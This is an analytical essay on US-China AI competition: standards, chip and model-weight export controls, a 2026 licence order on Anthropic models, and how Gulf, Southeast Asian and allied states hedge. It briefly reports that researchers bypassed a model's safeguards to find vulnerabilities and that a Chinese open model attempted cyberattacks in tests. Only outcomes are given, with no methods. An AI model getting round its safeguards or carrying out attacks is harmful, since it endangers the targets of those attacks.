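### Looking for a conflict between standards

Two standards conflict if no product can satisfy both. China came close to creating such a conflict in 2003, when it announced that every wireless network device sold in the country would have to use a Chinese encryption method called WAPI. American chipmakers would have needed a special version of their chips for China. China shelved the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006.

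There is little evidence of anything like this in AI. China's first national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks, published in October 2025, draws on the SC 42 standard on the same subject, which Europe has also adopted. *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, concludes that a company could build one risk-management process for both China and the EU. The Chinese standard grades organisations from "initial" to "optimised" and covers some distinctively Chinese concerns, such as "information cocoons", but neither feature contradicts the international text.

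China does write many standards at home. Its domestic AI committee, also called SC42, had published 43 by July 2025 and was working on 87 more, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025*. In April 2026 the committee reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, most of them only guidance documents. Several would help Chinese customers combine chips from different makers, for instance by specifying a common library for sending data between the chips. One proposed a single programming model for all kinds of chip. SESEC reports that feedback on this draft was overwhelmingly negative because many large chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

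These drafts could one day give Chinese chips a shared software layer that Nvidia does not support. For now, they address a split among Chinese companies more than a split between China and the United States.

A voluntary Chinese standard can still become a barrier. The body behind the risk standard has announced trial assessments in software, internet services, finance and defence, and SESEC expects large Chinese customers to start asking suppliers for a grade. But Chinese AI companies want to sell abroad, where incompatible rules would hurt them. Officials and companies including Huawei and Alibaba met in Beijing in April to discuss that problem. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents also treat common interfaces and technical standards as ways to get open models widely used.

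### The control on model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, gets the result of the computing power used to train the model, so a government that restricts chips has a reason to restrict weights too. The Biden administration did so in its AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 and required compliance from 15 May, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

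The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. Open-weight models were exempt. At 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 would reach that threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3600} \approx 70 \text{ million hours},$$

about 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. The control therefore covered only the largest models, and only those whose owners already had a commercial reason to keep the weights secret.

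BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. By then the Trump administration had briefly imposed a much broader control on two models.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards because the partners use it for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied in every country, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government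 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. It lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

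Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented in two respects. It treated a model itself as a controlled technology, where earlier rules had covered only weights or source code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The letter was private, and other departments did not review it. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no such review was necessary, and that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

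The letter probably did not keep much from China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order took away from allied users a capability that a Chinese company's model also had.

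A licence rule can work only on models that a company keeps on its own servers. Lutnick could make Anthropic disable Mythos within hours, but he had no such power over Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model whose weights were due to become public. The British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the planned release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, although it was well behind the best closed models. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tests, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, did so in about 20.

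The letter is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an American bloc, because it treated Britain and Japan the same way as China. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can withdraw access in days and "without regard to alliances".

### Barriers to each other's models

China's barriers are older and more systematic. Rules in force since August 2023 require any public generative AI service that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment, register, and uphold "core socialist values" in its output. Under 2024 guidance, companies should build such services on registered models, which in practice means Chinese ones. China also blocks ChatGPT's website. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal company use, so Chinese engineers can still work with American open-weight models.

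American companies add their own restrictions. OpenAI does not offer its services in China and began blocking Chinese developers' connections in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by Chinese companies.

Restrictions on Chinese models outside China have mostly started with DeepSeek's app. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the app because it was dissatisfied with the company's explanation of how it handled personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Australia, Taiwan and Texas banned the app from government devices. Many of these governments worried that the app sends whatever users type to servers in China. A company can avoid that problem by running the downloaded model on its own computers, but the model might still contain a hidden fault or write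 insecure code.

### What the chip controls caused

Most of these barriers would probably exist even if the United States had never restricted chip exports. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google moved its search service out of mainland China in 2010 rather than keep censoring results. China would also have blocked a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen massacre. Italy's action against DeepSeek over personal data can be explained without Chinese-American rivalry, since Italy had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over the same issue.

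| Division | Main cause | Likely contribution of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| American chatbots shut out of China | censorship | very little |
| DeepSeek's app blocked or kept off official devices | data protection, fear of espionage | very little |
| American developers refuse Chinese customers | security, distillation, competition | some |
| Licence requirement for Mythos and Fable | fear of cyberattacks | the legal method |
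| WAICO | Chinese ambition, demand from poorer countries | a grievance to rally around |

The chip controls matter most in the last two rows. Commerce had used the same kind of private letter to restrict Nvidia's chips, so it had a quick method ready when it became alarmed about a model. In his 2023 initiative, from which WAICO grew, Xi objected to countries disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". He announced it the day after BIS tightened its chip rules. Beijing must have written most of it earlier, but a year of controls had already given China something concrete to complain about. China would have wanted more influence over AI governance even without the chip controls, but it would have had a weaker case to put to Indonesia or Brazil.

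### Whether controls poison cooperation on safety

Critics argue that the controls make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on shared dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a system that escapes human control. If Washington says it wants the largest possible lead, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit training is another way to hold China back. Controls also encourage secrecy, because a company with smuggled chips will not let foreign inspectors into its data centre. By the reasoning of the June letter, an American developer would need a licence to let a Chinese safety researcher test its best model.

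The diplomatic record gives this argument some support. At the first official US-Chinese talks on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. But six months later, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The main chip controls, by then in force for two years, evidently did not prevent this agreement, though it was narrow and neither side could verify it.

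The published results of Trump and Xi's diplomacy in 2026 concerned trade. They include no joint testing of models, no system for the two countries to report AI accidents to each other and no limit on training.

Technical contacts were more specific. Besides the Singaporean proposal at SC 42, in August in the Chinese city of Dalian, officials from a group of Asia-Pacific economies that includes both countries discussed harmonising standards for responsible AI, according to Shenzhen Government Online. An agreed method for testing models would be useful in any later safety agreement, because the two sides would otherwise argue about what counts as a dangerous result, though it would not commit either side to act on such a result.

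### Chip controls as the basis of an agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the chip controls could be the start of an international safety system. His model is the treaty system for nuclear energy, in which countries accept inspections and get access to civilian technology. Under his proposal, governments would first regulate their own developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before any training run above 10²⁶ operations. An International AI Agency would then check that each country's regulation met a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

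To enforce this, the parties would give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owned it. Inspectors would later audit data centres at random, and the chips might have features that report tampering or their location. Belfield thinks chips are in one respect easier to monitor than nuclear materials, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the restricted goods on the main nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59.

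Parts of this system are already emerging for other reasons. They include the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act, the customer screening in the H200 rule and the November limit on unlicensed remote computing for Chinese companies.

No Chinese company can earn access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips by passing a safety inspection, as it could under Belfield's bargain, because the purpose of the controls is to keep China behind. The November limit allows about 760 H200s, which at 40 percent of their rated speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A rule meant only to catch training runs of that size within a year could allow about 8,000. Washington would therefore have to relax its controls considerably before it could offer access to chips as a reward for good behaviour. It would also have to convince Beijing that it would not take the reward away in the next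 trade dispute, which would be hard after the reversals over the H20 and H200.

Belfield's plan also depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips that few companies can make. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken it. Huawei's success would weaken it too, because if China could supply itself, the offer of American chips would lose most of its value and safety would be Beijing's only reason to join. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2030, so the offer would keep some value for a few years, but Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build.

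## Countries between the United States and China

Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Most of them depend on American chips, but few have given up Chinese models, investment or minerals to get those chips.

A country is aligned with one side if it prefers that side's technology and usually accepts its conditions, while still dealing with the other. It hedges if it keeps both as suppliers and rejects conditions that would make it lose either one. It excludes a side if it bars that side's chips, models or companies. Only exclusion meets the strict test of a bloc.

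| | Chips it installs | Models it uses | Conditions it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | mostly one side's | mostly one side's | most of one side's |
| Hedging | whatever it can get | both sides' | some from each, none that require a break |
| Exclusion | one side's, with the other's banned | one side's, with the other's banned | a duty to shut the other side out |

The chips a country uses are the weakest sign of whether it has joined a bloc, because Huawei has so few to export that a country using mostly Nvidia chips may never have had an alternative. The AI models it uses are a better sign, since anyone can download open models from either the United States or China. The best sign is what its government refuses, because refusing Washington or Beijing can harm the country.

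### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate how many AI chips each country could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on model weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes the aim as keeping chips and models from countries of concern while allowing them to go to low-risk countries and vetted companies.

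| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands | almost unrestricted |
| 2 | most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Poland and Switzerland | capped for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | presumption of denial |

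The basic cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP in total through 2027, which is

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000 \text{ H100s.}$$

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap. Vetted companies could exceed the cap under separate allowances, but an American cloud company could keep no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

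The tiers annoyed governments that considered themselves American allies. Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and seventeen in the second, so a company in Berlin could have bought chips freely while one in Warsaw could not. Nvidia and Oracle also attacked the rule, which would have limited their sales almost everywhere.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS said the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". President Trump was in Riyadh that day, and on the same trip he agreed to a plan that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, far more than the rule's basic cap would have allowed.

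BIS promised a replacement but, as Morrison Foerster point out, never fully settled what it would be. For eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. The rule that repealed it in November 2026 ended that uncertainty and restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam. The five countries it newly singled out had all been in the second tier. They no longer face a national cap, but their companies need American permission, while American companies operating there do not.

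### American packages and partnerships

The Trump administration set out to sell as much American AI as possible instead of rationing chips. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI exports programme, in which groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government chooses packages to support with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In February 2026 the White House added a scheme to include companies from the buying countries.

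One stated purpose of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. But it does not require buyers to give up Chinese technology, and the packages still need export licences wherever the chips in them do.

Pax Silica is a diplomatic group that the State Department started in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to AI models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States that month. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India in February. The Netherlands, which is one of the most important countries in the chain because of ASML, attended the first meeting but did not sign.

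In the declaration, which is not a treaty, the signatories say they will cooperate on supply chains, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. They don't commit to quotas or tariffs, or to ending trade with China. Membership doesn't guarantee them chips either. Singapore helped found the group in December 2025, but BIS still listed it in November 2026, along with Malaysia and Indonesia, as a place from which chips were unusually likely to reach China.

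The mineral partnerships are just as loose, though they involve more money. The Minerals Security Partnership of 2022 brought together the United States, the European Union and a dozen or so other governments to find investors for mines and refineries. In February 2026 Washington replaced it with a forum called FORGE, first chaired by South Korea, and Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading zone with minimum prices for minerals. In October 2025, Australia and the United States each promised at least $1 billion for projects within six months, and Japan agreed separately to choose projects jointly with Washington.

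A zone with minimum prices would come closer to a bloc than anything the members have accepted so far. To keep the price up, they would have to put tariffs on cheaper Chinese material, so a Japanese magnet maker would pay more for its oxides than its Chinese competitors. Members would then want protection for magnets too, and perhaps for motors. The existing agreements avoid this problem because they fund extra supply and leave everyone free to keep buying from China.

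### What China offers

China's most successful AI export is its free models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one automated system can download the same model thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

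Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the chatbot market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. The first two figures are weak evidence of preference, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve either country. The African figure is better evidence that a free chatbot attracts users who could have used an American one.

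Singapore is an even clearer case because it could afford any model. Its national AI programme built early versions of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, partly on American open models. In November 2025 the programme released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore is a close American partner, and it used a Chinese model for this public project without giving up any American chips.

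Huawei's AI chips are much rarer abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 Ascend chips by the end of 2026, then withdrew the statement within a day. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, in the low thousands, to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not yet closed a deal. Huawei doesn't publish export figures, so the total is uncertain, but the offers and plans that became public in 2025 covered a few thousand chips, with hardly any confirmed sales.

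Huawei sells very few Ascend chips abroad compared with the 1.5 million that Epoch expects it to make in 2026. This is mainly because China itself is short of chips, but also because of American pressure. A data centre that relies on Nvidia has a lot to lose by ignoring the Commerce Department's warning against using Ascends. Huawei's telephone networks and cloud services are far more common abroad than its AI chips, so it has customers to approach if it ever has chips to spare.

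Minerals are the third part of the offer, and China sets conditions on them too. In August 2025 it told India it would ease supplies of rare earths, fertiliser and tunnelling machines. According to Indian press reports that autumn, Beijing wanted assurances that the heavy rare earths would not end up in the United States. An H200 buyer has to make a similar promise to BIS, and an Indian motor maker could give both assurances without contradicting itself.

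### The Gulf states

The strongest evidence that countries have to choose between the United States and China comes from Abu Dhabi. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

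The reward came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. Even at the older B200's total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000 per chip, that comes to 1.26 billion TPP per company, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap for a whole country.

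G42 cut ties with China on hardware and investment but still used Chinese models. In September 2025, it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. In Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco installed DeepSeek's model in a Dammam data centre in early 2025, and Huawei has run a cloud centre in Riyadh since 2023. The Gulf states therefore side with the United States on chips but hedge between it and China on nearly everything else.

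They also have bargaining power that few other countries can match, because they can offer cheap energy and enormous sums to invest. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres as well as their own. A poorer country that broke with Huawei might get much less in return.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and many of the data centres' tenants are Chinese. The US government suspects that some of the AI chips sent to Malaysia do not stay there. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but innocent explanations could account for part of it. For example, China may record a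 server assembled in Penang and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore.

Malaysia's government accepted the November rule within two days. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply and said his ministry would contact the country's 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia told operators not to do business with them.

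By December Johari sounded more impatient. He asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, and wondered how Malaysia could enforce anything "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). His complaint is fair, but the new licences should produce that information for future shipments, though not for chips that arrived before November, because applicants have to name their customers. BIS would still have to share the information with Malaysia.

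The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December he would let Washington dictate where American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia. But he would not accept terms that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing there and producing for their own markets. The November rule makes a somewhat different demand, about chips going into Malaysia. Anwar was describing wider negotiations with the United States and may have confused the two demands.

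He publicly refused to exclude China but accepted American conditions on American goods, a clear example of hedging. A week earlier, he had said that Malaysia leaned to neither side, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He added in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) that foreign investors who wanted Malaysia's help to protect their supply chains would have to pay for it.

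Whether Malaysia can keep refusing American demands depends on what Washington asks for next. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, and Google alone has a $15 billion project in the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim can reject a ban on Chinese factories because Washington has not yet made the ban a condition for buying Nvidia's chips.

### Singapore

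Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its sales in its 2025 financial year to customers in Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2 percent of sales. Companies use Singapore to handle invoices for chips going elsewhere. The gap alone is therefore not evidence of smuggling, though this practice makes smuggling easier to hide.

Singapore's government first defended its reputation, saying that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The home affairs ministry also complained that American investigators had done little to help with its own inquiries, despite repeated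 requests.

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took a slightly different position from Anwar's. He said Singapore would help American officials check how chips were being used, but that enforcing other countries' export controls was not its role, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). This distinction may matter little in practice, because if Singapore lets American inspectors into a data centre and they find a Chinese tenant above the limit, BIS can enforce the controls from Washington.

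Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, praised this cooperation and said he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". That suggests Singapore could get off the list and obtain licences more easily if it accepted closer supervision. Chinese companies could presumably still rent there below the threshold, so even this arrangement would not fully exclude them.

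### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's central bank expects little damage if businesses can explain their investments to Washington, since the rule is not an outright ban, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). The bank had not yet consulted those businesses when it made this assessment. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of Southeast Asian data-centre capacity linked to China at 32 to 63 percent. The range is so wide that the estimate must depend heavily on what counts as a link, but even the lower figure would mean that about a third of the region's capacity has customers or owners whom BIS will want to examine.

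The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that the exemption for American companies could give their cloud businesses an advantage over other operators in Thailand. In the five countries, the rule's immediate effect is to shift data centres from local and Chinese owners to American ones. Their governments would get American chips either way, but would have less control over them if American companies owned the data centres.

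A deal in Indonesia shows why Washington wanted the rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought for a data centre in Jakarta. At about 36,000 TPP each, the chips provide 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the limit that BIS set a year later. The deal was apparently legal at the time, and Indosat could have made it for purely commercial reasons, without favouring China. Indonesia has meanwhile promised Washington easier access to its minerals and signed up to China's AI cooperation organisation.

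Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects of the US chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) describes two projects at stake: a supercomputer for the federal government and Redata, an incentive scheme for private data centres. Brazil wants the supercomputer partly to depend less on foreign technology companies, but it will now need an American licence to buy the chips.

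ByteDance's TikTok is also behind a very large data centre planned for Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil. If the centre is used mainly to recommend videos, BIS's exemption for recommender systems might cover it. If ByteDance trained language models there, its suppliers would need a licence. Brazil could therefore host a Chinese company using American chips with US approval, as long as someone checks what the chips are used for.

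All five governments have a reason to cooperate, because Washington has threatened penalties for tolerating evasion. These penalties include blacklisting companies, as Stan reported when the rule appeared. The governments can still try to change the rule, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

These three countries make things that both the United States and China need, which exposes them to pressure from both. Japan lost most of its yttrium supply from China in a dispute over Taiwan. It has also restricted exports of chipmaking machines at Washington's request, though China recently provided about two-fifths of the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of such machines.

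South Korea has a great deal to lose from a break with either the United States or China. Samsung and SK Hynix built some of their largest memory factories in China, and those factories are worth tens of billions of dollars. For years the companies could send American equipment there under a standing permission. BIS withdrew it in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and then allowed shipments for 2026 under annual approvals, which the companies now need to maintain the factories. South Korea is also expecting more than 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised it in October 2025.

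The Dutch case shows how quickly the pressures can conflict. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which is on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 the affiliates rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took control over the company's decisions, citing fears that Wingtech was moving technology out of Europe. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

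China answered on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. Beijing let shipments resume after the Busan truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. It has always said that it acted for its own reasons, but whatever its motive, it backed down within two months because Nexperia could not finish its products without the Chinese factory.

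That experience helps explain why the Dutch are fighting the MATCH Act. China bought about a third of ASML's machines by value in 2025, and the Netherlands has already seen how Beijing treats a government it thinks is acting for Washington. All three countries are aligned with the United States on advanced technology, but each has resisted when this threatened a whole industry's business in China.

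### India and the European Union

India and the EU would prefer not to depend on either the United States or China, but their efforts to become independent have so far relied mostly on American chips. India's government has gathered about 38,000 AI processors, nearly all of American design, for researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices. India is also one of the few large democracies to actually exclude Chinese technology, having banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020. The ban was a response to a deadly border clash and had nothing to do with export controls. Yet in January 2025 India's technology minister announced that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's models.

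The EU plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A 2024 law also aims to ensure that by 2030 no single outside country supplies more than 65 percent of the EU's needs for any strategic mineral at any stage of processing. But in a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. A European data centre may therefore be sovereign in the sense that Europeans own it, while the United States has a say in who can use it.

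Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can realistically have only a limited kind of sovereignty, which is control over their data and over the computers that run finished models. They estimate that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so only a handful of states can keep pace with the leaders. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, pooling resources with neighbours, and keeping open-weight models in reserve in case the US government withdraws a closed one, as it did for eighteen days in June 2026.

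The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so a country that follows this advice becomes a hedger even if its government is firmly pro-American. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the reserve is more politically exposed than people assume. Washington could make giving up Chinese models a condition of buying chips, or Beijing could tell its developers to stop publishing them.

### Whether countries have to choose

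For now, most countries can satisfy both powers, because Washington mainly restricts who may use American chips and Beijing mainly restricts who may receive Chinese minerals. A Malaysian data centre can turn away large Chinese tenants while a Malaysian factory keeps its promise not to pass Chinese dysprosium to an American arms maker. Neither government has made other countries give up the other's AI models.

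Companies have less freedom than countries to work with both the United States and China. G42 had to choose between them, and an operator in Johor whose Chinese tenant uses 2,000 H200s will have to choose too if BIS refuses a licence. A country can hedge by having some companies serve one side and some the other, although the November rule makes this harder by favouring American owners.

Choosing between the United States and China would become unavoidable if one country's law required what the other's forbade. China already has the legal means to create such a conflict. Under rules issued in 2021, its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, can order companies in China not to comply with foreign restrictions it considers unjustified. In May 2025, MOFCOM warned that anyone who helped enforce the American guidance on Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law. It has rarely gone far in acting on such threats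 against foreign companies, probably because China wants their investment.

The first serious test could come on 17 February 2027, when data centres already serving large Chinese customers will need licences. Suppose an operator with businesses in both Johor and Shanghai evicts a Chinese tenant to keep its supply of Nvidia chips. If Beijing punished the Shanghai business, hedging between the two powers would become much harder throughout Southeast Asia. Other operators would conclude that they could obey Washington and keep their Chinese trade if Beijing did nothing.
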